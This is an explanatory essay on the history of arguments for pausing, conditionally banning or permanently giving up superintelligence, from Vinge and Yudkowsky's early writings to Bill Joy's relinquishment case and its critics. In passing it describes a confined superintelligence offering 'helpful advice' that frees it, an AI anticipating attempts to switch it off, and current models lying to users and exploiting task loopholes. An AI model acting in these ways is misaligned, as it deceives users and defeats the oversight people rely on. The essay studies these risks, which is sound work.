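# Pausing or Forever Forgoing Superintelligence: How AI Safety Thinkers Have Argued About Restraint

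## Pause, conditional ban, permanent renunciation: what the words mean

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. In the 2020s, a growing number of scientists, politicians and other public figures have asked governments to slow, halt or forbid that work. Many want to delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely, while others want nobody ever to build it.

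The best-known case for stopping is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research non-profit. Despite the title, both hope superintelligence will exist one day. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky writes for them both that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI had likewise said that its objective was a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day), but added in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.

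The two positions are compatible because the book's claim has a qualifier that is missing from its title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the claim as concerning a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Soares gave much the same qualifier on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile Torres complains that most readers will take the title literally, when the authors mean only a superintelligence that arrives in the near future. That seems a fair reading of the title, though the authors state their hope openly on the book's site.

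### Superintelligence, AGI and alignment

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that he knew of no single standard one. He defines it as an AI better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. Soares, talking to Persuasion, required only that it beat the best human at every mental task. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has used two wordings for the same campaign. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence*, of October 2025, describes an AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires superiority at only "most" of them. The difference hardly matters in an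 open letter but would in a statute, since an AI that beat every mathematician and programmer alive but could not run a business for a year might fall under one wording but not the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as people across nearly all mental tasks. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come before superintelligence, and they fear that an AGI able to do AI research could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. The treaty they drafted for MIRI would therefore halt development before anyone builds such an AGI. So a workable ban on superintelligence probably has to cover some less capable AI too, and people will lose some things they would have liked to have. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities first among their proposal's drawbacks.

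Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, want. This is difficult because engineers do not write out a modern AI's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody knows how to adjust them by hand to give the AI a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues take today's failures as evidence that the problem is far from solved. Users can still craft inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. These systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, and people disagree about how much can be inferred from their failures. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book does not settle.

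The definition refers to both "its makers" and "humanity", but the two can want different things. An AI perfectly aligned with a dictator could endanger everyone else. People who ask for a *safe* superintelligence therefore usually mean more than an aligned one. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists to sign the 2025 statement, told Hardin that researchers must learn to design systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use".

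### Four forms of restraint

Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately slower rate. A hypothetical rule of this kind might read: "No developer may train more than one model a year, or use more than twice the computing power it used to train its last one." Companies would keep working towards the same goal but reach it later.

A pause is a halt of fixed or expected length, after which development resumes. For example, a rule might say that no one may train a model larger than today's largest before 1 January 2029. Training larger models would then resume on that date even if researchers had learned nothing about alignment. People who propose a pause are betting that something useful will happen before it ends.

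A conditional ban is a prohibition of no fixed length that governments lift once stated conditions hold. For example, it might forbid anyone to build a superintelligence until an international panel of scientists has certified a method of controlling it. The Future of Life Institute statement calls for a ban of this type, to be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

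Relinquishment is giving up a technology for good, with no condition under which anyone would build it. The rule would be "No one may build a superintelligence." At first, a conditional ban and a relinquishment would forbid the same acts and require the same policing. They would differ only once somebody claimed to have met the condition. A later parliament could repeal a permanent ban too, so relinquishment differs from a conditional ban more in the intention of the people who adopt it than in its enforcement.

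Few writers use these terms consistently. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported it as a call for a moratorium, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, titled his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and another signatory, told Hardin that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's reading fits the condition about scientific consensus. It fits the condition about public buy-in less well, since drug regulators don't ask whether the public likes the idea of a new drug before approving it.

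That condition may also be the harder one to meet. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, includes an argument that both conditions are too messy for anyone to satisfy cleanly, so the ban becomes permanent in practice. The guide compares this to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which much of the public kept opposing for decades after scientists had largely agreed that they were safe. The source is slight, and the comparison proves little by itself, since plenty of countries run nuclear plants. Still, it shows how people who meant to delay a technology could end up renouncing it.

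### Whether a safe one is possible, and whether it would be good

People who argue about restraint often conflate whether anyone can make a superintelligence safe with whether a safe one would be good. A person can answer either question without answering the other, which gives four combinations of answers.

| Can anyone make it safe? | Would a safe one be good? | Restraint this supports | If the restraint never ended |
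|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, in time | Yes | Pacing, a pause or a conditional ban, depending on how long safety takes | A great loss |
| Yes, in time | No | Relinquishment, with a conditional ban as a stopgap at most | No loss |
| No | Yes | Relinquishment | A loss, but a smaller one than building it |
| No | No | Relinquishment | No loss |

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity could solve alignment in principle but is nowhere near doing so now. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the idea that people must take the benefits of superintelligence now or lose them for good. He says the choice is between rushing, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to build it properly. This reply works only if alignment is possible. If it isn't, the wait would never end, and giving up superintelligence permanently would be one of the options after all.

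The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it is impossible, or close to impossible, to guarantee that a superintelligence will be safe. In a passage that Torres quotes in Truthdig, he points out that a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so its makers would need a guarantee covering every future version. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. But physicists can derive the impossibility of perpetual motion from a law, and Yampolskiy gives no such law in the passage.

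Suppose he is right and persuades a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human abilities. Yudkowsky says that he and Soares both dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". The persuaded transhumanist would have to vote for a permanent ban, just like someone who never wanted superintelligence at all. But she would still think humanity had lost something enormous, as a patient can refuse a cure that would certainly kill her and still wish there were a better one.

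Other people object even to a superintelligence that works exactly as intended. Bioconservatism is the view that technology should not be used to alter human nature in basic ways. A bioconservative might trust the engineers completely and still reject superintelligence if its main effect would be to remake human beings. Torres makes a related objection from a different starting point. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a top moral priority). Torres argues in Truthdig that people who hold these views want superintelligence to bring about a world of posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far greater than those of any present human. Torres expects that our own species would be pushed aside in such a world and eventually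 disappear. Torres also doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, and so wants a permanent ban and would not see what it prevented as a loss.

The signatories of the 2025 statement hold different positions. Bengio told Hardin what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that he expects to get there. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry also said there was no need for superintelligence, and both would rather have controllable AI tools. It is hard to tell which position "unnecessary" implies, because a person could welcome a safe superintelligence and still think that ordinary tools would bring most of the benefit for much less risk.

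Most people are unsure whether superintelligence can be made safe, and a conditional ban appeals to them because it lets them act before they have made up their minds. Someone who is sure the condition can never be met may also sign, expecting the ban to be permanent. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, but they don't show how many signatories ultimately want superintelligence.

### Who would lose if it were never built

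The size of the loss would depend partly on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count. If a seventy-year-old woman has a heart disease that a superintelligence could have cured, and a ban outlasts her, the years of life she loses count in full. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count too. If a superintelligence would have enabled people to settle another planet, and a million people are never born there because of the ban, their missing lives are a loss on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view.

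The two views judge delay differently. For the woman with heart disease, waiting thirty years is as bad as waiting forever. Someone who adds up all the lives that might be lived over the next million years will think a thirty-year delay hardly matters but permanent restraint is a disaster on the scale of extinction. On this second view, never building superintelligence can count as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Torres is certain that Yudkowsky and Soares would call it one. MIRI did not use the term in its 2024 footnote, but wrote that never building such systems would "squander a great deal of potential", which suggests a similar view.

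Some argue that humanity must gamble on superintelligence at once for the sake of people who are dying now, since every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence out of human control would kill those people along with everyone else, and that they have better chances with ordinary medical research, narrow AI that speeds it up, and the preservation of their brains until medicine can revive them. Brain preservation is also a gamble, since nobody has yet revived a person from a preserved brain. The rest of his answer depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain, but many experts, according to Scher and colleagues, put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. At that figure, a patient with a year to live who thought only of herself might well accept the risk.

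### Two questions to ask of any proposal

Because the labels are unreliable, it helps to ask what would end the restraint under each proposal. The answer may be a date, a condition, a vote, or nothing, and if there is a condition, somebody has to judge whether it has been met. The Future of Life Institute statement doesn't name anyone to make that judgement. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is plainly meant to be temporary, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists buying time for research into "the safe design of superhuman minds" as one of its purposes. Yet none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, contains a test that would lift the ban. Amending the treaty would require unanimous agreement from an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, so either could keep the ban going indefinitely, though any state could leave on twelve months' notice.

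Advocates of restraint also differ in whether they would regret it if it never ended. MIRI would, and Torres would not. This difference affects what people put into their proposals. Those who would regret a permanent ban have a reason to fund the research that could end it, to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them, and to worry about who holds the veto. Those who would be content with one have no reason to work on a way out, and may well see any exit as a weak point that a company will eventually exploit.

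## The 1990s: superintelligence as a goal

In the 1990s, the people who talked most about superintelligence mostly wanted it to arrive soon. They were transhumanists, and many of them belonged to the extropian movement, named after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy (the tendency of things to run down). The philosopher Max More, one of its founders, set out its ideals in the *Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times during the decade. He wanted people to live without a fixed limit on lifespan, become more intelligent, and keep expanding into the universe. He also preferred voluntary cooperation to central control, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban. In 1998 an international group of transhumanists wrote the *Transhumanist Declaration*, which also discusses ageing, the limits of the intellect and our confinement to one planet.

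A superintelligence looked like a shortcut to all of this. A machine that was better than people at science could work on both ageing and space travel, whereas a biologist who slowed ageing would do nothing for space travel. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's recollection that he had started out wanting interstellar empires along with "supercomputers and artificial intelligence and effective immortality". By then Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive before even an interplanetary empire, so whoever ran the empire would no longer be human in the present sense.

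### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

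Vinge reasoned that an intelligence greater than ours would speed up all progress, including progress in building still greater intelligences. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that, for this reason, the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had given this condition too little attention. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

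Vinge allowed that the Singularity might be impossible. Some philosophers and scientists doubted that a machine could ever think, and others doubted that computers were anywhere near powerful enough. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed. If so, the gap might be as much as ten billion-fold. Vinge thought that in that case hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress.

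But he thought the Singularity would happen if it was possible. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", the work would go on, because every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it first. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them.

Anyone who proposes a worldwide ban has to answer this argument. It is weakest when applied to superintelligence itself, because an advantage tempts only people who expect to benefit from it. Vinge himself doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence, and he thought it might wipe out humanity. A general who believed that would see nothing to gain by building one before his rivals. The argument is much stronger for the intermediate steps. A country that refuses a better code-breaking program gives up a real advantage, and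 nobody can say in advance which improvement will go too far. So a ban would need either a limit that everyone can recognize or enough shared fear to make governments stop well short of the danger, giving up some useful technology.

Vinge also considered whether people could control a superintelligence. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines physically or binding them with rules, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that also set him free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them,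 and that competition would then favour the dangerous version.

Vinge wrote that he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable if superhuman intelligence were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Yet he did not propose cutting back AI research. He compared humanity to someone starting an avalanche, who can't stop it once it is moving but may have some say in where it starts. He recommended more work on "intelligence amplification," which meant making people more capable through better computer networks, better interfaces and teams of humans and machines. He thought this was probably an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI, since the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems.

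### Yudkowsky and the case for hurrying

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. His announcement, *Sites* (1996), gave readers an "interim meaning of life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He also had an argument that it would come very fast once it began. Computing power was doubling about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as human researchers took over the design of computers. After two years they would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take them only one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

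2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky's argument about doublings implied that computing power would, in theory, be infinite after four years. Robin Hanson (1996), then at the California Institute of Technology and later a well-known economist, objected on the extropians' list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doublings. This was a good objection, because chips are made in factories, and a designer who thinks twice as fast can't make a factory's concrete set twice as fast. Less extreme versions of the argument can survive it, since progress could speed up a great deal without becoming infinite.

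Anyone who expects a superintelligence to end ageing and disease has a reason to hurry, because delay means more deaths. Yudkowsky later put the toll at 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. On those figures, bringing the Singularity forward by one week would save about a million people. This calculation assumes that the superintelligence would save people. A 2026 version of the argument included the risk of extinction.

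Yudkowsky disagreed with Vinge about the easiest route to superintelligence. Alongside the essay he published "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is "a net evolutionary disadvantage", because evolution would probably have already made any simple change that was an improvement overall. A drug that sharpened concentration, for instance, might leave people less able to notice danger. An AI has no such evolutionary history, and its designers could rewrite any part of it.

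In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding further ones, until it could "decide what to do next". He wanted open-source programmers to write its core, companies to build an industry around it, and a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, to pay for the final stages.

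Yudkowsky also wanted to hurry because he feared nanotechnology. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, perhaps through war, and that only a superhuman intelligence could reliably prevent that, so the AI had to come first. He set 2010 as the target and said that 2005 would be better. Torres, in Truthdig, counts this among a string of failed predictions, along with a claim in the early 2000s that the institute's team would build a superintelligence in about 2008. The dates were wrong, but in the *Plan* Yudkowsky described 2010 as a probable deadline and allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

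In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but he expected some people to react badly to the Singularity, on moral grounds or because of what they had seen on *Star Trek*. He hoped that the "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else. He wrote that his followers should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade the regulations if they passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or even China.

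The *Plan* suggests that he cared what happened to humanity. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. He wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible.

### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. MIRI (2024) writes that its founders set out to speed up the arrival of superintelligence because they assumed that "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". This assumption explains a gap in the *Plan*. If a more intelligent being is also a more moral one, its makers can let it decide what to do next and don't need to choose its goals with much care.

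Discovering that an act is wrong gives a machine no reason to avoid it unless the machine already cares about doing right. The assumption that greater intelligence brings better morals has some basis, since people often do wrong because they have misunderstood something, and they sometimes behave better once they see the consequences. A superintelligence might also discover moral truths, if there are any, as it would discover truths of mathematics. But an AI built only to manufacture as many batteries as possible would not start to care about people as it became more intelligent. It would learn how much they want to stay alive, and that knowledge would help it predict when they might try to switch it off.

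By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky came to this conclusion when he first looked into the alignment problem, which he then called the Friendly AI problem. He decided that he had been "completely wrong", and the institute shifted its focus to alignment around 2003. The change was probably more gradual than this suggests, since he had already published a long work on how to create a Friendly AI in 2001. He later called everything he had written up to the end of 2002 obsolete.

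Yudkowsky still thought that a superintelligence was possible, that it could improve itself very quickly, and that a good one would bring enormous benefits. But he no longer expected goodness to come automatically with intelligence, and without that belief both of his reasons for hurrying failed. Building a superintelligence sooner would not save the 150,000 people who died each day if it killed everyone, and building it before nanotechnology would be little use if it was just as deadly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", Good's term for the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky had wanted to start.

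Even when MIRI began asking governments for a worldwide halt in the 2020s, it still hoped that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence. It had come to believe that delay was worth its drawbacks.

MIRI took about twenty years to go from fearing an unaligned superintelligence to campaigning for a halt. It explains that an international agreement had seemed so obviously hard to reach and enforce that, until recently, it put much more hope in a technical solution. This is close to Vinge's view that laws would fail. If nobody can stop the technology, the remaining option is to make sure that the first superintelligence is a good one, and for years MIRI expected that it, or a group much like it, would have to build that superintelligence.

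### A plan for building it safely

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tried to define what a safe superintelligence should aim at. He did not want programmers to write their own moral beliefs into the machine for it to enforce forever. A programmer in 1700 might have written in a defence of slavery, and there is no reason to think that people today have corrected all their moral mistakes.

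He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. These are their "extrapolated" wishes. If a man asks for a drink without knowing it is poisoned, his extrapolated wish is not to drink it. "Coherent" means that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

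The main doubt about the plan is whether enough agreement would remain. A devout believer and an atheist might know more and think faster but still want very different worlds. The AI would then either do very little or have to favour some people over others. Whom to include is also in question. If only people alive now count, the dead and the unborn have no say, and neither do animals unless people care about them. Yudkowsky could reply that any other goal raises the same questions, and that the programmers usually get their way.

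Even a perfect answer to these questions would not have made the machine safe, because someone still had to work out how to give an AI this or any other goal and make it keep that goal while it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky wanted to solve that problem before anyone switched the machine on, so his plan required its own builders to wait, but it did nothing to make anyone else wait.

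## 2000 to 2005: Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies

Four years before Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Bill Joy argued that some technologies were too dangerous for anyone to develop. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in *Why the future doesn't need us*, which Wired magazine published in April 2000. He had helped to write an influential version of the Unix operating system and to design microprocessors, and he feared that his tools would help someone build "the technology that may replace our species".

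Joy's worry dated from 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil expected people to gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. The passage that troubled Joy most described people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, until society became too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would be suicide. Joy learned on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but thought this reasoning had some merit. The scenario doesn't require machines to rebel, and AI safety researchers now discuss the same worry as "gradual disempowerment".

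### Why he feared them more than the bomb

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics because he thought they shared a danger that nuclear weapons lack. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine could keep multiplying after its maker lost control of it.

He also expected these technologies to be much easier to misuse. Anyone who wants an atomic bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, closely guarded information and a large organisation. Joy thought that a small group, or even one person, would soon be able to do as much harm with knowledge alone. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies to sell, so they could profit from continuing but not from publicising the dangers.

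Joy illustrated the danger of genetic engineering with a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague. He remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. On nanotechnology, he quoted Drexler's warning that tiny replicating machines could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario known as gray goo. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. From there he saw only a small step to a robot species. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined the continents, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems displaced nearly all of those marsupials within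 a few thousand years.

Joy conflates two dangers here. The plague frightened him because a malicious person could make it cheaply, but the robot species would be a threat even if well-meaning companies built it at great expense. A rule that stopped lone biologists from ordering dangerous genes would not stop the companies.

### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy argued against relying on shields, or defensive technologies. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He briefly extended the objection to genetics and robotics, claiming that the side effects of developing defences would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That claim is too broad, since a vaccine is a shield against a virus, and a vaccine factory is much less dangerous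 than a plague. It is more convincing for superintelligence, because a machine able to defeat a hostile superintelligence could do just as much damage if it turned hostile. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had relied on a shield of this sort, a superhuman AI that would protect people from nanotechnology.

Joy also dismissed escape into space, since most people would be left behind and the dangers might follow the rest. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he never listed. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, so he evidently did not want to end all genetic engineering. But he didn't say where to draw the line, and his critics mostly attacked the broadest version of the proposal.

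Joy argued that verifying relinquishment gets harder as forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, and nuclear research divides fairly well into military and commercial kinds. The new technologies don't divide that way, so inspectors would have to look inside private companies and monitor computer networks as well as buildings. In return, Joy wanted new protections for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy.

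Joy named no condition that would end the restraint. He came closest when he remarked that the new powers would be much less troubling if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. He would have regretted some of the losses from relinquishment, since he acknowledged the technologies' "untold promise" and expected to find progress "somewhat bittersweet" from then on. But he doubted that near immortality was the best utopia to aim for, and he thought people's material needs had a limit, a theme the environmental writer Bill McKibben soon took up in his book *Enough*.

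### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment can work was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without preconditions or commitments from other countries. Joy explained that these weapons took enormous effort to create, but other countries or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it did not create them. Most of the world's governments later joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and Joy also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as a success.

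The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian president admitted what had happened until Boris Yeltsin did in 1992. Joy called the American renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example" without dealing with this history. He also wanted a system of verification "similar to that for biological weapons", only much bigger, but the treaty had no inspectors. Negotiators were trying to add inspections while he wrote, and the attempt collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors, would have been a better model.

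Soviet cheating doesn't refute the reasoning that Joy attributed to the United States, because a country that never invents a weapon has nothing for its rivals to steal. This is a partial answer to Vinge, who thought a country that refused an advance would only hand it to someone else. But the United States lost very little by giving up biological weapons in 1969, because it already had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose far more.

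Banning a weapon also restricts less than banning a general technology. The 1972 treaty forbids germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so doctors and biologists could keep their vaccines and laboratories. Joy wanted to restrict knowledge that medicine and industry also need. A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to the treaty, if governments could agree on which AI systems it covers.

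### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's account of the danger. In *Promise and Peril*, a rebuttal published that October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He said they disagreed about "granularity", meaning how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to abandon all modern technology. Kurzweil thought it was impossible to abandon even one field, such as nanotechnology, because it resulted from many projects with different goals all making things smaller. He also argued that abandoning such a field would deprive cancer patients of treatments, and that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

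He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers keep the field but give up particular dangerous designs, such as machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another of his examples was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture," in which a machine would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. If the server stopped sending them, the copying would stop.

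The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, was already drafting rules of this kind. Its guidelines grew out of a February 1999 workshop whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. They wanted each device to depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that any device that escaped would starve. They also wanted designers to encrypt each device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it. Otherwise a slightly altered copy might still work, and the devices could evolve. Joy took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

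Joy's suggestion is hard to reconcile with a note to his own essay. The note quotes David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology regulation, who had argued that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. No insurer could pay for it either. If the policy had to cover that risk, Joy's requirement would amount to a ban, and if it covered only smaller accidents, it would leave out the risk that most worried him.

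The Foresight participants declined to endorse any treaty. They reasoned that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave nanotechnology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. The ban would fail if one chemist could do the work alone, but the evaders might never manage it if it took a whole industry. The same document suggests that moral repugnance may have held back biological weapons even though they are fairly easy to make, which implies that an imperfect ban can still be worth having.

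The objection about evasion also applies to fine-grained rules, since a terrorist who ignored a ban would be unlikely to add the vitamin. Such rules mainly prevent accidents. Kurzweil relied on surveillance and defences to counter malice, and used computer viruses as a test case. He estimated that the damage they did was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers, because defences had kept up with them. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something deadly. But the owner of an infected computer can usually restore the files, while a defence that appears after a plague is first released comes too late for its first victims.

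Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines that the guidelines were meant to control. By 2004 the Foresight Institute was describing a design in which nanoscale machines would work like robots on a factory line. Such a factory would not need machines that could survive in the wild, and any machine removed from it would be inert. It is much harder to separate the usefulness of superintelligence from its danger, because both come from its ability to outthink people. Researchers could still give up particular designs, such as an AI that rewrites itself without supervision, but a rival who kept that design might get ahead of them.

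### Max More's moral objection

The extropian philosopher Max More thought relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of getting six billion people to agree to it at practically zero, since the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible countries and leave the technology to people full of hatred. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster, along with defences against its misuse. He took runaway AI more seriously than genetic engineering, but hoped people would absorb each advance into their bodies and organisations, so that there would never be a separate population of machines to fight.

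More's moral objection starts from ageing. He wrote that he saw human extinction happening every day, "one by one", and that people had got used to it. He therefore counted deaths from ageing among the harms of a ban. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a believer accepts a small sacrifice now to avoid an infinite loss later, and said that Joy had biased the comparison in the same way by ignoring the harm relinquishment would do.

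More was right that Joy said little about what relinquishment would sacrifice. But Pascal's argument works even if God almost certainly doesn't exist, whereas Joy was not relying on a remote possibility. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, an optimist, who would say only that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. More's comparison between ageing and extinction also works only on the person-affecting view, since ageing, unlike extinction, allows for later generations.

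More would have opposed relinquishment even if it had made humanity safer. He thought survival alone was not enough, and he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits for their own sake. Evidence about danger could therefore not have fully settled his dispute with Joy.

### Had Joy forgotten society?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), which accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of the plants at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had slowed the industry "to a crawl". Something similar was happening to genetically modified crops, where protests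 and boycotts had put companies on the defensive in about a year. Brown and Duguid expected social forces to slow the technologies Joy feared too. They also thought each step in his story, such as the one from replicating molecules to a robot species, was much bigger than he made it sound.

Some of Brown and Duguid's confidence has aged badly. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, but people now hold long conversations with AI systems every day. Their historical point is better, though less reassuring than they suggest. The public turned against nuclear power largely because of accidents, and a society can learn only from accidents it survives. The protests that slowed genetically modified crops were also a form of restraint, which people chose because somebody had raised the alarm. Brown and Duguid more or less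 accepted this. They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, who had predicted famine, and H. G. Wells, who had expected technology to crush society. They thought that both men, by warning of these outcomes, had helped to prevent them.

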